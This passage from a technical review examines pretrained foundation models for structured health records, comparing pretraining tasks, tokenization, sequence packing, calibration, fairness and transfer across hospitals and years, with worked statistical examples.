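They looked for an explanation in the attention weights, averaging the attention each code received before and after fine-tuning. In the supervised model, 48 of the top 50 codes stayed in the top 50, and the scores from before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.997. In the self-supervised model, none of the top 50 stayed, and the correlation was 0.131. After fine-tuning, four of the supervised model's top five codes concerned the heart or circulation, compared with two of the self-supervised model's top five.

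This suggests that the supervised model had already learned most of what it needed and that fine-tuning changed little. However, the researchers also tuned how many layers to freeze (leave unchanged) during fine-tuning. If the best supervised model had many frozen layers, its attention could hardly have changed. A more direct test would be to apply the supervised model to doxorubicin patients without fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't report this.

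The study also lacks a count baseline, which matters more here than in most studies because the larger group has 41,653 labelled events. A hospital could train boosted trees directly on that group and use them for patients on doxorubicin. If the trees also reached 0.70, the transformer would be unnecessary.

### Deaths within a year

To test whether the pretraining helped with a different outcome, the researchers fine-tuned the same pretrained models to predict death within 12 months, which occurred in 574 of the doxorubicin patients (10.4%). The self-supervised model did best, with an AUROC 2 points above the baseline, while the model pretrained on heart events scored 1 point below it.

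Supervised pretraining on heart events did not help the model predict deaths. Many deaths in this cohort were presumably due to cancer, which a model of heart risk can do little to predict. Mataraso and colleagues go further and conclude that supervised pretraining on one outcome can make predictions of another worse, but a drop of 1 point is too small to establish that when the margin of error is about ±0.02 for each model.

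The experiment also leaves out an obvious fourth model, pretrained to predict death in the larger group. Testing it would show whether supervised pretraining again performs best when the pretraining and target outcomes match, or whether that result is specific to heart events.

### When the large database has labels

For many outcomes, labeling a large database takes almost no work. If a definition based on codes and dates is good enough for the small cohort, a computer can apply it to every other patient in the database. Researchers often assume that self-supervision is the best use of a large database because it needs no labels, but the doxorubicin study is evidence that teams that can label patients this way should try supervised pretraining. The study covers one hospital and only one outcome for which the two tasks matched.

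The approach has fewer uses than self-supervision. If the outcome is a rare disease, every known case may already be in the small cohort. If someone has to read charts to establish the outcome, labelling 400,000 patients is not feasible. A team also needs access to the large database and has to repeat the pretraining for each new outcome, whereas other hospitals can download a self-supervised model and adapt it to many tasks.

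The two methods can be combined, as Ma and colleagues do by adding supervised training to ReClaim after its self-supervised pretraining. MOTOR's pretraining task, predicting the time until various events, resembles supervised training on many outcomes at once. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) extends this idea with ORA, a pretraining task in which the network predicts both when a code will occur and the value that comes with it, such as a test result. The paper also explains that it has been hard to tell which task is best because researchers who introduce a new one often change the architecture, preprocessing and tokens at the same time.

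### One token or two

Those other choices may matter as well. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept next-code prediction as the pretraining task and varied how events become tokens. They used the records of about 2 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They trained eight models, one for each combination of three two-way tokenization choices, all with the same core of 115.6 million parameters.

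A tokenizer can encode a test and the range of its result as one token, as CLMBR-T does, or as two. Using one token more than doubles the vocabulary but makes the sequences about half as long.

The researchers also compared two ways of representing time. They either inserted tokens for the time between events or used the patient's age in days as each token's position, which attention uses when comparing two events. Finally, they chose whether to include the steps of hospital work. If these steps are included, a laboratory test appears when a doctor orders it, again when a nurse takes the sample and again when the result arrives.

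Guo and colleagues fitted linear probes for 74 tasks, mostly predicting abnormal test results, treatments and scans during the rest of a hospital stay. They then estimated the effect of each choice with the model

AUROC = b₀ + b₁·(single tokens) + b₂·(age as position) + b₃·(work steps) + uₜ + error

where each bracket is 1 or 0 and uₜ allows for some tasks being easier than others.

| Choice | Change in AUROC (95% interval) | Tasks improved, of 74 | Pretraining compute |
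| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single tokens for code and value | +0.008 (0.007 to 0.009) | 73 | 39.5% less |
| Age as position, not time tokens | +0.007 (0.005 to 0.008) | 71 | 9.6% less |
| Work steps included | +0.007 (0.006 to 0.008) | 64 | 35.6% more |

The average AUROC ranged from 0.865 for the worst combination to 0.886 for the best. The gains were about the same with only 32 labelled examples, so they matter for small cohorts too.

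Single tokens helped only when the data included values. In a further experiment with codes alone, the one-token and two-token models did equally well. Adding the values back raised the one-token model by 0.9 points and barely changed the two-token model. With separate tokens, "top tenth" means high blood sugar after a glucose test and possible kidney trouble after a creatinine test. The model has to learn thousands of such combinations, and hospital data may be too limited for that. The advantage was the same when both models received the same number of events, so it didn't come from single tokens fitting more history into the input.

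Time mattered less. Using age as position was only 0.3 points better than giving the network just the order of events, and inserting time tokens was 0.3 points worse. Removing the time between events also had little effect for tEHR.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They reflect differences between tasks but not between pretraining runs, because Guo and colleagues pretrained only one model for each combination. A model that happened to start from good random weights could do better on all 74 tasks. The experiment with values removed makes luck a less likely explanation for the single-token result.

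On MIMIC-IV, the data from a Boston hospital, single tokens again added 0.8 points. The other two choices had no clear effect there. The age positions came from a children's hospital, and the Boston patients were adults.

### Packing patients into training sequences

Developers must also decide which parts of which records to train the network on. A common method, borrowed from language models, joins all patients' histories end to end and cuts random windows from the result. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, identify two problems with this method. A window can contain the end of one patient's history and the start of another's, so the network uses the first patient's diagnoses as context for the second. Patients with long records also dominate training. In MIMIC-IV, half of the patients have fewer than about 340 tokens, while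 some have well over 10,000.

To control the second problem, the researchers set patient i's share of the training predictions to about

πᵢ = Mᵢ^α / Σⱼ Mⱼ^α

where Mᵢ is the number of tokens in the record that the network has to predict. Take two patients with 100 and 10,000 such tokens. With α = 1, as in the usual method, the second counts 100 times as much as the first. With α = 0 they count equally, and with α = 0.8, the value that the researchers chose on validation data, the ratio is about 40.

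Their best method, Ordered Global Stream, sorts patients by record length before joining their records, so that neighbours in a window have similar weights. It then samples windows according to those weights and blocks attention between patients. An alternative, Patient Sampling, fills each window from a single patient's record.

The models were tested without fine-tuning on four MIMIC-IV tasks about deaths and intensive care. Each model generated 20 possible futures for each patient, and the predicted risk was the share of those futures in which the event occurred. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

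| Method | F1 | AUPRC | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual method | 0.420 ± 0.017 | 0.486 ± 0.010 | 0.844 ± 0.004 |
| Usual method, attention between patients blocked | 0.430 ± 0.015 | 0.492 ± 0.004 | 0.845 ± 0.004 |
| Patient Sampling | 0.419 ± 0.032 | 0.481 ± 0.018 | 0.839 ± 0.012 |
| Ordered Global Stream | 0.459 ± 0.017 | 0.499 ± 0.007 | 0.849 ± 0.008 |

Ordered Global Stream raised F1 by 3.9 points (9.3%) and AUPRC by 1.3 points (2.7%) over the usual method. Nearly half of the AUPRC gain came from blocking attention between patients. AUROC rose by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

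F1 probably improved more than the other metrics because of the threshold used to calculate it. The researchers counted a patient as high-risk if the predicted risk was at least 50%, but only 2% of hospital stays in the test data ended in death. With such a high threshold, a modest rise in predicted risks can improve F1 a great deal without much change in how patients are ranked. A hospital could get some of the same benefit by lowering the threshold.

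Repeating the training five times was important. *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (Placidi, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) had reported that Patient Sampling beat the usual method on the same four tasks, with an AUROC of 0.842 against 0.834. Over five runs in the later study, with slightly different settings, Patient Sampling did slightly worse than the usual method. Ordered Global Stream also beat the usual method with blocked attention in four other settings, including data from South Korea and from many US hospitals, but with only one run of each model per setting.

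A lower pretraining loss didn't mean better predictions. The loss was lowest at α = 1, where Ordered Global Stream had an AUROC of 0.834 on validation patients, compared with 0.861 at α = 0.8. The researchers measured the loss on windows cut in the usual way, which give long records more weight, so it favours models trained with the same emphasis.

### How these gains compare with pretraining

A point of AUROC is harder to gain when the score is already high, so it helps to compare changes by the fraction of wrongly ranked patient pairs they correct. At an AUROC of 0.64, 36% of pairs are in the wrong order. Raising the AUROC to 0.70 corrects a sixth of them.

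| Change | AUROC | Wrongly ranked pairs removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Med-BERT's pretraining, pancreatic cancer in hospital records | 0.752 to 0.817 | 26% |
| Supervised pretraining, heart events | 0.64 to 0.70 | 17% |
| Best instead of worst tokens, 74 tasks | 0.865 to 0.886 | 16% |
| Self-supervised pretraining, deaths | 0.79 to 0.81 | 10% |
| Self-supervised pretraining, heart events | 0.64 to 0.65 | 3% |
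| Ordered Global Stream, four tasks | 0.844 to 0.849 | 3% |

Each choice about tokens or packing has a small effect compared with effective pretraining. Together, though, the three token choices made as much difference as supervised pretraining did for heart events, and more than self-supervised pretraining did for either outcome. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the token choices matter in practice, because few developers would make the worse choice all three times. Fine-tuning might also shrink the differences, since Guo and colleagues used only linear probes and Placidi and colleagues trained no task-specific model.

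A hospital that downloads a pretrained model can't change the model's tokens or how its developers packed the records. It can only compare finished models on its own patients, and a few hundred labelled cases may be too few to detect a difference of one or two points.

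## The Columbia benchmark: accuracy, calibration and fairness

Researchers at Columbia University published a benchmark of pretrained models in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tested six models on 14 tasks, using records of over 6 million patients from Columbia and from MIMIC-IV, the public Boston database. They fitted linear probes on 100 to 100,000 labelled examples, so the results show how the models compare as the number of labels grows.

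The researchers restricted each task to patients at risk of the outcome. Without that restriction, a model can score well just by identifying who isn't at risk. Suppose that 80% of the patients without the outcome could never have had it, and that a model ranks all of them below everyone else but ranks everyone else at random. A patient with the outcome then ranks above those 80% every time and above the other 20% half the time, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90. Among the patients at risk, the only ones a clinic would use the model for, the AUROC is 0.50.

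MOTOR, the model pretrained to predict the time until various events, ranked first in discrimination (how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it). Its average rank was 1.79 in one of the benchmark's two rankings and 1.33 in the other, where 1 would mean it came first on every task. Average ranks reflect how consistently a model outperforms the others, but not by how much.

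### How MOTOR learns

A model that predicts whether an event happens within a year needs patients with a full year of records. If a patient moves away after eight months, researchers usually have to leave them out or assume that nothing happened in the other four. Time-to-event models can use the eight months by treating the record as censored, meaning that the event had not occurred by the time the record ended.

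*MOTOR* (Steinberg, Fries and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of model into a pretraining task. At each event in a patient's history, the transformer estimates the time until each of 8,192 codes next appears. It uses only the past, as in next-code prediction, but the target can be years away.

For each code, the network divides the future into periods and estimates a hazard λₚ for each period p. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs among patients who haven't had it yet. The probability of having no event by time t is

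S(t) = exp(−Σₚ λₚuₚ)

where uₚ is the time spent in period p before t. The loss for one code is

L = Σₚ (λₚUₚ − δₚ log λₚ)

where Uₚ is the time that the patient was observed in the period without the event, and δₚ is 1 if the event occurred in that period and 0 otherwise.

The invented patient from the first section is diagnosed with diabetes in October 2020, and her heart failure appears 525 days, or 1.44 years, later. If, on the day of the diabetes diagnosis, the network estimates a heart failure hazard of 0.02 per year for the first year and 0.04 per year for the next two years, it predicts a risk of 1 − exp(−0.06) = 5.8% within two years. The first year contributes 0.02 to the loss and the second period contributes 0.04 × 0.44 − log 0.04 = 3.24, so the total is 3.26. With a hazard of 0.10 in the second period, the loss would have been 2.37, so training raises that hazard. If her record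 had ended after six months, the loss would have been only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and training would have lowered the first hazard slightly.

Estimating a separate hazard for thousands of codes in every period would take many parameters. Steinberg and colleagues reduce the number by computing

log λₖₚ = Mₚ · βₖ

where the vector Mₚ describes the patient in period p and βₖ describes code k. Each code has one vector for all periods, on the assumption that the risk factors for a disease stay mostly the same over time. Most patients never receive most codes, so the researchers could also store the training targets compactly, which cut the memory needed for them from 4 GB to 0.05 GB per batch.

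This design makes it easy to adapt the model to a new disease. The pretrained network already supplies the patient's vector for every period, so a linear probe only has to learn one new β.

### What the time-to-event task adds

Steinberg and colleagues pretrained MOTOR separately on two databases. One has records of 2.7 million patients from an academic medical centre. The other, from the company Merative, has insurance claims for 78 million people, of whom up to 55 million were used for pretraining. The researchers removed the codes for six diseases from the pretraining targets, then used MOTOR to predict those diseases.

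They also trained the same network from scratch, searching the same range of settings. Their strongest conventional baseline on the hospital records was a random survival forest, which combines many decision trees to predict event times. The table gives the time-dependent C statistic, a version of AUROC for event times. The pretrained models are fine-tuned, and the averages are over the six diseases.

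| Disease | Hospital: forest | Hospital: from scratch | Hospital: next-code pretraining | Hospital: MOTOR | Claims: forest | Claims: from scratch | Claims: MOTOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coeliac disease | 0.729 | 0.696 | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.705 | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| Heart attack | 0.836 | 0.795 | 0.862 | 0.887 | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.831 |
| Lupus | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.842 | 0.863 | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
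| Fatty liver disease | 0.802 | 0.821 | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.824 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.798 | 0.821 | 0.834 |
| Stroke | 0.840 | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.875 | 0.746 | 0.775 | 0.794 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.787 | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.784 | 0.805 | 0.820 |

On the hospital records, pretraining raised the average by 7.2 points. Next-code prediction alone gave 5.5 of those points, so about three-quarters of the benefit came with either pretraining task and a quarter only with the time-to-event task. The time-to-event task was significantly better than next-code prediction on four of the six diseases. For fatty liver disease and pancreatic cancer, it added half a point or less.

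On the claims data, pretraining added only 1.5 points. The transformer trained from scratch already beat the forest by 2.1 points, so more than half of MOTOR's lead over the forest came from the transformer itself. Steinberg and colleagues point out that pretraining matters most on the smaller hospital dataset. A larger database usually has more labelled patients for each task, so pretraining adds less.

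These tests favour MOTOR somewhat, because both the tasks and the score concern event times, which the network was pretrained to predict. But MOTOR also beat every baseline on 13 other tasks, which were based on conditions mentioned in radiology reports and were less like its pretraining targets. The Columbia result adds support because it comes from another research group and covers a wider set of pretrained models.

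### Few labels and rare outcomes

In the Columbia benchmark, MOTOR's lead was generally largest with few labels and shrank as labels were added. CLMBR-T's lead over count-based trees on EHRSHOT followed the same pattern.

Steinberg and colleagues also found that MOTOR, with a linear probe, needed only 5% of the labelled data to match the survival forest. That is a stronger result than Med-BERT's tenfold reduction in labelled data compared with a weak recurrent network. But 5% of a large cohort can still be a lot of patients, so the result doesn't show how well MOTOR would perform with 100. MOTOR's performance fell much faster when the researchers cut the pretraining data than when they cut the labels.

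The lead was small for two outcomes in the Columbia benchmark, stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, both with a prevalence below 1%. One difficulty is that a random sample contains hardly any cases. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a sample of 100 patients has a 61% chance of containing none, and a sample of 1,000 contains about five. However good the pretrained vector is, a probe can't learn which direction corresponds to leukaemia from patients who don't have it. The test set also has few cases, so small differences between models are hard to detect.

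Rarity may not be the whole explanation. Coeliac disease is also rare, yet it had the largest gain from MOTOR's pretraining on the hospital records, at 10.6 points. The ReClaim paper also reports gains on rare diseases. How much pretraining helps probably depends on both the number of cases and whether the record contains early signs of the disease.

In the Columbia benchmark, full fine-tuning did not reliably close the gaps left by the probes, even though it can change what the vector contains. It also helped MOTOR little in Steinberg and colleagues' tests, where it beat the linear probe by an average of 0.4 points on hospital records and 0.6 on claims. CLMBR-T gained more from fine-tuning on MIMIC-IV, but with far more labels than a small cohort provides. A hospital with a few hundred labels could therefore reasonably start with a probe, which also takes much less compute to train.

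### Good ranking, wrong risks

The models that ranked patients best in the Columbia benchmark were worse calibrated when there were few labels. An invented example with 1,000 patients and 72 cases shows how both can be true.

| Group | Patients | Cases | Observed frequency | Predicted risk | Predicted cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 100 | 30 | 30% | 45% | 45 |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 10% | 8% | 24 |
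| Low | 600 | 12 | 2% | 0.5% | 3 |

The model ranks the groups correctly, with an AUROC of 0.78, and predicts the right total number of cases. But its predictions are too extreme in both the high-risk and low-risk groups. If a clinic offered a treatment with serious side effects to everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, it would treat 100 people whose actual risk is 30%. The low-risk group would have four times as many cases as predicted.

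The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Predicting the average risk of 7.2% for everyone gives a score of 0.0668. The model in the table scores 0.0623, and it would score 0.0598 if it kept the same ranking but its risks were correctly calibrated. Miscalibration therefore removes about a third of the improvement that the model's ranking makes possible.

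Fitting many coefficients to few patients often causes this kind of overconfidence. With 100 training patients and a vector as long as CLMBR-T's, a logistic regression can usually find weights that separate the cases from the others perfectly, and it then lowers its loss further by pushing the predicted risks towards 0 and 1. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits this, but the right size of the penalty is hard to determine from 100 patients. Such overfitting is one likely reason for the Columbia finding.

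The usual remedy is to fit a second logistic regression with the model's log-odds as its only input. In the example, multiplying the log-odds by 0.6 and subtracting 0.73 would make all three risks almost exactly match the observed frequencies, without changing the ranking. But fitting those two numbers requires labelled patients who weren't in the training set. Another 100 patients would include only about seven cases, so the correction would be rough.

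Time-to-event models can also misstate risk because of how they handle death. Steinberg and colleagues treat death as censoring, as if the patient had left the database, so the model predicts the risk a patient would have if they couldn't die of anything else first. Consider a frail patient with a stroke hazard of 0.05 per year and a hazard of 0.30 per year for death from other causes. The two-year risk of stroke is 1 − exp(−0.10) = 9.5% if we ignore those deaths, but (0.05 / 0.35) × (1 − exp(−0.70)) = 7.2% if we account for them. The researchers acknowledge that censoring at death may not suit every setting.

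They also dropped some censored patients who carried little information, to make the task datasets smaller. This can make an outcome look more common than it is, which matters less for comparing rankings than for telling a patient their risk.

### Differences between groups of patients

The Columbia researchers also ranked the models on fairness, meaning whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. An overall score can hide a failure in a small group, since a group that makes up 5% of patients has little effect on the average.

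Steinberg and colleagues did a similar check, comparing MOTOR's C statistic with the survival forest's within sensitive groups. MOTOR generally ranked patients better, and the single exception was not statistically significant. This suggests its higher overall accuracy didn't come at the expense of any of these groups. But a model can improve for every group and still work much better for some than for others. The C statistic also doesn't measure calibration, so a model could overstate risk in one group and understate it in another without changing the rankings within either group.

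Even a model that is well calibrated in each group may be unfair if the labels are wrong. Suppose that 10% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors test the first group more often and so diagnose 90% of its cases, compared with 60% in the second. The records would show the disease in 9% of the first group and 6% of the second, and a model that predicted these risks would look perfectly calibrated in both. A clinic that screened everyone with a predicted risk above 8% would invite the first group and miss the second, whose members are more likely to have an undiagnosed case. Comparing models on coded outcomes can't reveal this problem, because the codes omit the undiagnosed cases. Detecting it requires information from outside the records, such as a study that tested everyone.

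### Repeated codes

Because chronic diagnoses recur, diagnoses already in a patient's history are much easier to predict than new ones. *Risk Horizons* (2026) introduces a method for predicting a patient's next events. On MIMIC-IV, the method found 64.6% of the future diagnoses that were already in a patient's history, but only 8.4% of the new ones.

With a gap that large, the overall score depends heavily on how many of the future diagnoses are repeats. If half are repeats, the method's overall recall is 0.5 × 0.646 + 0.5 × 0.084 = 0.365. If 70% are repeats, it rises to 0.477, although the method is no better at predicting either kind. A hospital with many chronically ill patients would therefore seem to have a better model.

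Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, studied this problem in a model of records from 1.29 million New York patients. That model is a forerunner of RAVEN, in which Gao and colleagues gave repeated codes less weight. Suppose a patient has a dementia code at ten visits in a row. A model that copies the codes from the previous visit misses the first dementia code and predicts the other nine correctly. Its recall is 90%, but it never predicts dementia before the diagnosis.

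To detect this, Rajamohan and colleagues defined the on-time rate as the share of patients flagged no later than their first diagnosis, among those who develop the disease and whom the model flags at some point. The copying model would score zero. They then reduced the weight of repeated codes in pretraining by varying amounts and measured the effect on predictions of dementia and pancreatic cancer. A stronger reduction generally raised the on-time rate but lowered overall precision and recall. Choosing a model by its overall scores would thus tend to favor one that was worse at early warning.

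Their main test avoided the problem by excluding any patient whose history already contained a code for the disease. They also excluded patients diagnosed within a year of the prediction, since doctors may already have been investigating them. The two-year task therefore covers only diagnoses made in the second year. The researchers compared their model, which was not fine-tuned, with a fine-tuned BERT.

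| Task | AUROC, no fine-tuning | AUROC, fine-tuned BERT | AUPRC, no fine-tuning | AUPRC, fine-tuned BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dementia, 2 years | 0.814 | 0.731 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Dementia, 5 years | 0.781 | 0.721 | 0.106 | 0.146 |
| Knee osteoarthritis, 2 years | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Knee osteoarthritis, 5 years | 0.693 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Rajamohan and colleagues conclude that their model matches and sometimes exceeds fine-tuned BERT. That holds for AUROC, where their model was 6 to 8 points ahead on dementia and 2 points behind on osteoarthritis, but BERT had the higher AUPRC on all four tasks. For dementia, their model ranked patients better overall, but BERT was better at picking out the few at the highest risk, so a clinic that could follow up only a small number of people might prefer BERT.

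*Context Clues* (2024) reports that health records are far more repetitive than ordinary text, partly because old entries are copied into new ones. On EHRSHOT, the Brier scores of CLMBR-T and of the paper's own models got worse as patients' records became more repetitive. This is consistent with the New York findings, because copying helps a model predict the next visit's codes but not a new outcome. However, the Brier score also depends on how common an outcome is. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a score of 0.0099 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.09 at 10%. Patients with repetitive records are probably sicker, so some of the worsening may reflect more frequent outcomes rather than repetition itself.

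### Missing details

Readers can check for problems like these only if a paper describes its methods fully. A 2026 scoping review in JAMIA, a medical informatics journal, identified missing methodological detail as a weakness of research on these models.

For a disease prediction task, the most important details to report include whether the researchers excluded patients who already had the disease and how soon after the prediction a diagnosis could count. If a dementia paper doesn't report whether existing cases were excluded, a high AUROC could mean that the model recognises people who already have a dementia code. If it doesn't report how soon a diagnosis could count, the model may be detecting patients whom a doctor has already referred to a memory clinic. A paper should also report how the researchers sampled patients without the outcome and how many labelled patients they needed in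 total, including those used to choose settings and correct the predicted risks.

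## Moving a pretrained model to later years and other hospitals

Most of the tests so far drew their training and test patients from the same hospital and the same years. In practice, a hospital applies a model to patients who arrive later, and may have downloaded it from another institution. When tested on later years, pretrained models have lost less accuracy than count-based ones on some tasks and more on others. Results across hospitals conflict. One Stanford model did well in Toronto, Boston and Italy, while another did poorly at Columbia.

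### Why accuracy falls

A model learns how codes relate to outcomes in its training data, and that relationship can change. If surgeons start sending patients home two days after a knee replacement instead of seven, the code for the operation stops predicting a long stay. If a hospital opens a cancer centre, it starts admitting sicker patients. Coding systems change too. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, and the usual code for primary hypertension went from 401.9 to I10. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that predictions from diagnosis codes got slightly worse over the years, then much worse after the switch.

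Hospitals also differ in all these respects. Epic, which makes health record software, developed a widely used sepsis model on data from 2013 to 2015. When the model was tested at Michigan Medicine on data from 2018 and 2019, it did worse than expected and raised many false alarms. Both the time and the place had changed, so the test can't show which mattered more.

### Stanford admissions from 2009 to 2021

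Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, kept the hospital the same and varied only the years. They pretrained an early version of CLMBR on Stanford records from 2009 to 2012 to predict each day's codes from the days before. They fitted linear probes on admissions from the same four years. The baseline was a logistic regression on the codes in four time windows, plus indicators for abnormally high or low test results.

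Both models then made predictions for later admissions. The table shows how much AUROC they lost compared with 2009–2012.

| Task | Test years | Loss, pretrained model | Loss, count baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay of a week or more | 2013–2021, average | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Transfer to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3% | 4.4% |

The paper reports that after five to nine years, performance had fallen by an average of 3% for the pretrained model and 7% for the count-based baseline. These averages cover only tasks on which performance clearly fell, and they appear to leave out readmission, where the pretrained model lost more. On the fourth task, death in hospital, the baseline did not clearly decline. The pretrained model ranked patients better than the baseline in every period on all tasks except readmission, but its calibration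 was sometimes worse.

Guo and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a network how codes relate to each other, and that these relations change less than the link between any one code and an outcome. If doctors switch from one blood-pressure drug to another, for example, a pretrained model may give both drugs similar vectors, while a baseline that uses code counts has a separate column for each.

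More pretraining data also improved predictions for 2020 and 2021. But the larger datasets ran up to 2019 and the smallest stopped in 2012, so part of the improvement may have come from newer records.

### From Stanford to Toronto and Boston

Rasmy and colleagues had already moved Med-BERT from hospital records to claims, but they fine-tuned all its weights on thousands of patients in the claims data. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2023) tested how much local training a hospital needs. The study applied Stanford's CLMBR-T to records from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (1.8 million patients) and to the Boston records in MIMIC-IV (340,000 patients). The eight tasks were to predict death in hospital, long stays, readmission and five abnormal test results.

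They first left the model unchanged and fitted a linear probe on local patients. They also tried continued pretraining, which resumes next-code prediction on local patients before the probe is fitted. For comparison, they pretrained the same network locally from random weights and trained boosted trees on code counts. The table shows the average AUROC using all the labelled patients.

| Model | Toronto | Boston |
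| --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees on counts | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model as it stood | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Same network, pretrained locally from scratch | 0.900 | 0.850 |

Without further pretraining, the Stanford model was about 2 points ahead of the trees at each hospital, a difference within the margin of error. About two-thirds of its lead in Toronto came from one task, low sodium, and only 92 of nearly 38,000 patients there had that outcome. The trees were 4 to 5 points better at predicting long stays at both hospitals. Continued pretraining added 2 points on average, which made the model's overall lead over the trees statistically significant. The model then did about as well as one pretrained locally.

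The trees' inputs had time windows but, from the description, appear to have lacked test results. Five of the eight tasks were to predict laboratory results, the type of task where richer inputs had helped the trees most on EHRSHOT, so better inputs might have closed much of the gap.

The advantage was larger with few labels. In the next table, half of the training patients had the outcome wherever there were enough cases.

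| Training patients | Toronto: trees | Toronto: as it stood | Toronto: continued | Boston: trees | Boston: as it stood | Boston: continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.573 | 0.691 | 0.719 | 0.561 | 0.651 | 0.704 |
| 32 | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.567 | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| 128 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 512 | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.858 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.803 |
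| 1,024 | 0.809 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.807 |

After continued pretraining, 128 labelled patients were enough for the model to come within a point of tree-based models trained on all the data. Without continued pretraining, the Stanford model's lead in Boston was gone once 512 labelled patients were available.

These numbers understate the labels a hospital would need. Guo and colleagues chose each model's settings using the full validation set, about 5,700 labelled patients in Toronto, because they assumed hospitals would have larger sets for evaluation. The trees may also have had settings unsuited to tiny samples, since their scores hardly changed between 8 and 32 patients, then jumped at 64. With 32 patients in Boston, the trees had a very low calibration error, 0.004, probably because they gave almost everyone the same average risk.

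To undo the effect of the balanced samples, the researchers converted each predicted risk p to

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b)/b)

where b is the true frequency of the outcome. In the first section's example of a disease with a frequency of 1%, this turns the inflated risk of 92% back into 10%. After the correction, the Stanford model was better calibrated than the trees at most training sizes. At Columbia, where the training samples kept the natural frequencies, the count baselines were better calibrated with few labels.

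Continued pretraining also reduced the number of local records needed. Using 10% of the Toronto data or 40% of the Boston data, it gave results that did not differ significantly from those of a local model pretrained on all of that hospital's data. Each of these subsets contained roughly 115,000 to 160,000 patients. Continued pretraining was also 58% to 70% faster than pretraining from scratch. A hospital with only about 16,000 patients, 1% of the Toronto data, would do better to use the Stanford model unchanged than to pretrain its own.

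The choice of pretrained model matters, however. The model pretrained in Toronto had an average AUROC of 0.782 in Boston, below the 0.807 of tree models trained there. It was pretrained on children's records, and the Boston patients were adults. Stanford's records include both children and adults.

### The same model in Italy

In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) used CLMBR-T unchanged at a hospital in Pavia to predict the length of 81,371 stays from the first day's records and any earlier visits. They measured performance with R², the share of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale) that a model explains.

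The best model using CLMBR-T's vectors had an R² of 0.705, compared with 0.685 for the best model using counts. Much of both scores came from differences between departments, since a simple model with only age, sex, department and recent admissions already reached about 0.5. Within rehabilitation and oncology, counts did slightly better. The median error was 3.0 days with the vectors and 3.1 to 3.2 with counts, a difference that would matter little to someone planning beds.

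Nicora and colleagues also trained the models on older admissions and tested them on admissions from the Covid-19 period. R² was 0.65 with the vectors and 0.608 with counts. The gap was about twice as large as in the main test, which fits the Stanford finding that performance can decline less in later years with pretrained models.

### Why the Columbia result differs

The Columbia benchmark, *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025), tested a model pretrained at Stanford by fitting linear probes on Columbia patients. The model uses Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the sequence. It consistently did worse than the same architecture pretrained at Columbia, and also worse than the best count-based baseline.

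The first of these findings agrees with the Toronto study, where the unmodified Stanford model was also about 2 points behind a locally pretrained one. The two studies disagree only about the count baseline, and most of that disagreement may have little to do with transfer. Even the Mamba model pretrained at Columbia had an average AUROC of only 0.75 with plenty of labels, while the best baseline had 0.76. A model that transferred as well as CLMBR-T did would lose about 2 more points and fall clearly below the baseline.

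The Columbia baseline was also stronger. For each task, Jeanselme and colleagues reported the best of four count-based models, two of which used the highest and lowest test values in several time windows. In addition, 11 of the 14 tasks were to predict diagnoses. On EHRSHOT, the trees also did best against CLMBR-T on new diagnoses, once they had enough labels.

Jeanselme and colleagues point to differences in how much care patients receive. They report 118.4 "distinct events" per patient per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford, but their appendix shows that these figures count days with at least one recorded event. Individual laboratory tests were about twice as frequent at Stanford (1,718 a year against 817), and drugs and procedures were also more frequent. The Columbia average may be high partly because a patient observed for only a few days, with events on each day, counts as using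 care almost daily.

The Stanford figures also come from the EHRSHOT patients, who are not typical of the pretraining population. The two hospitals clearly record care differently, but the gap between 118.4 and 28.6 is a poor measure of how far the model had to transfer.

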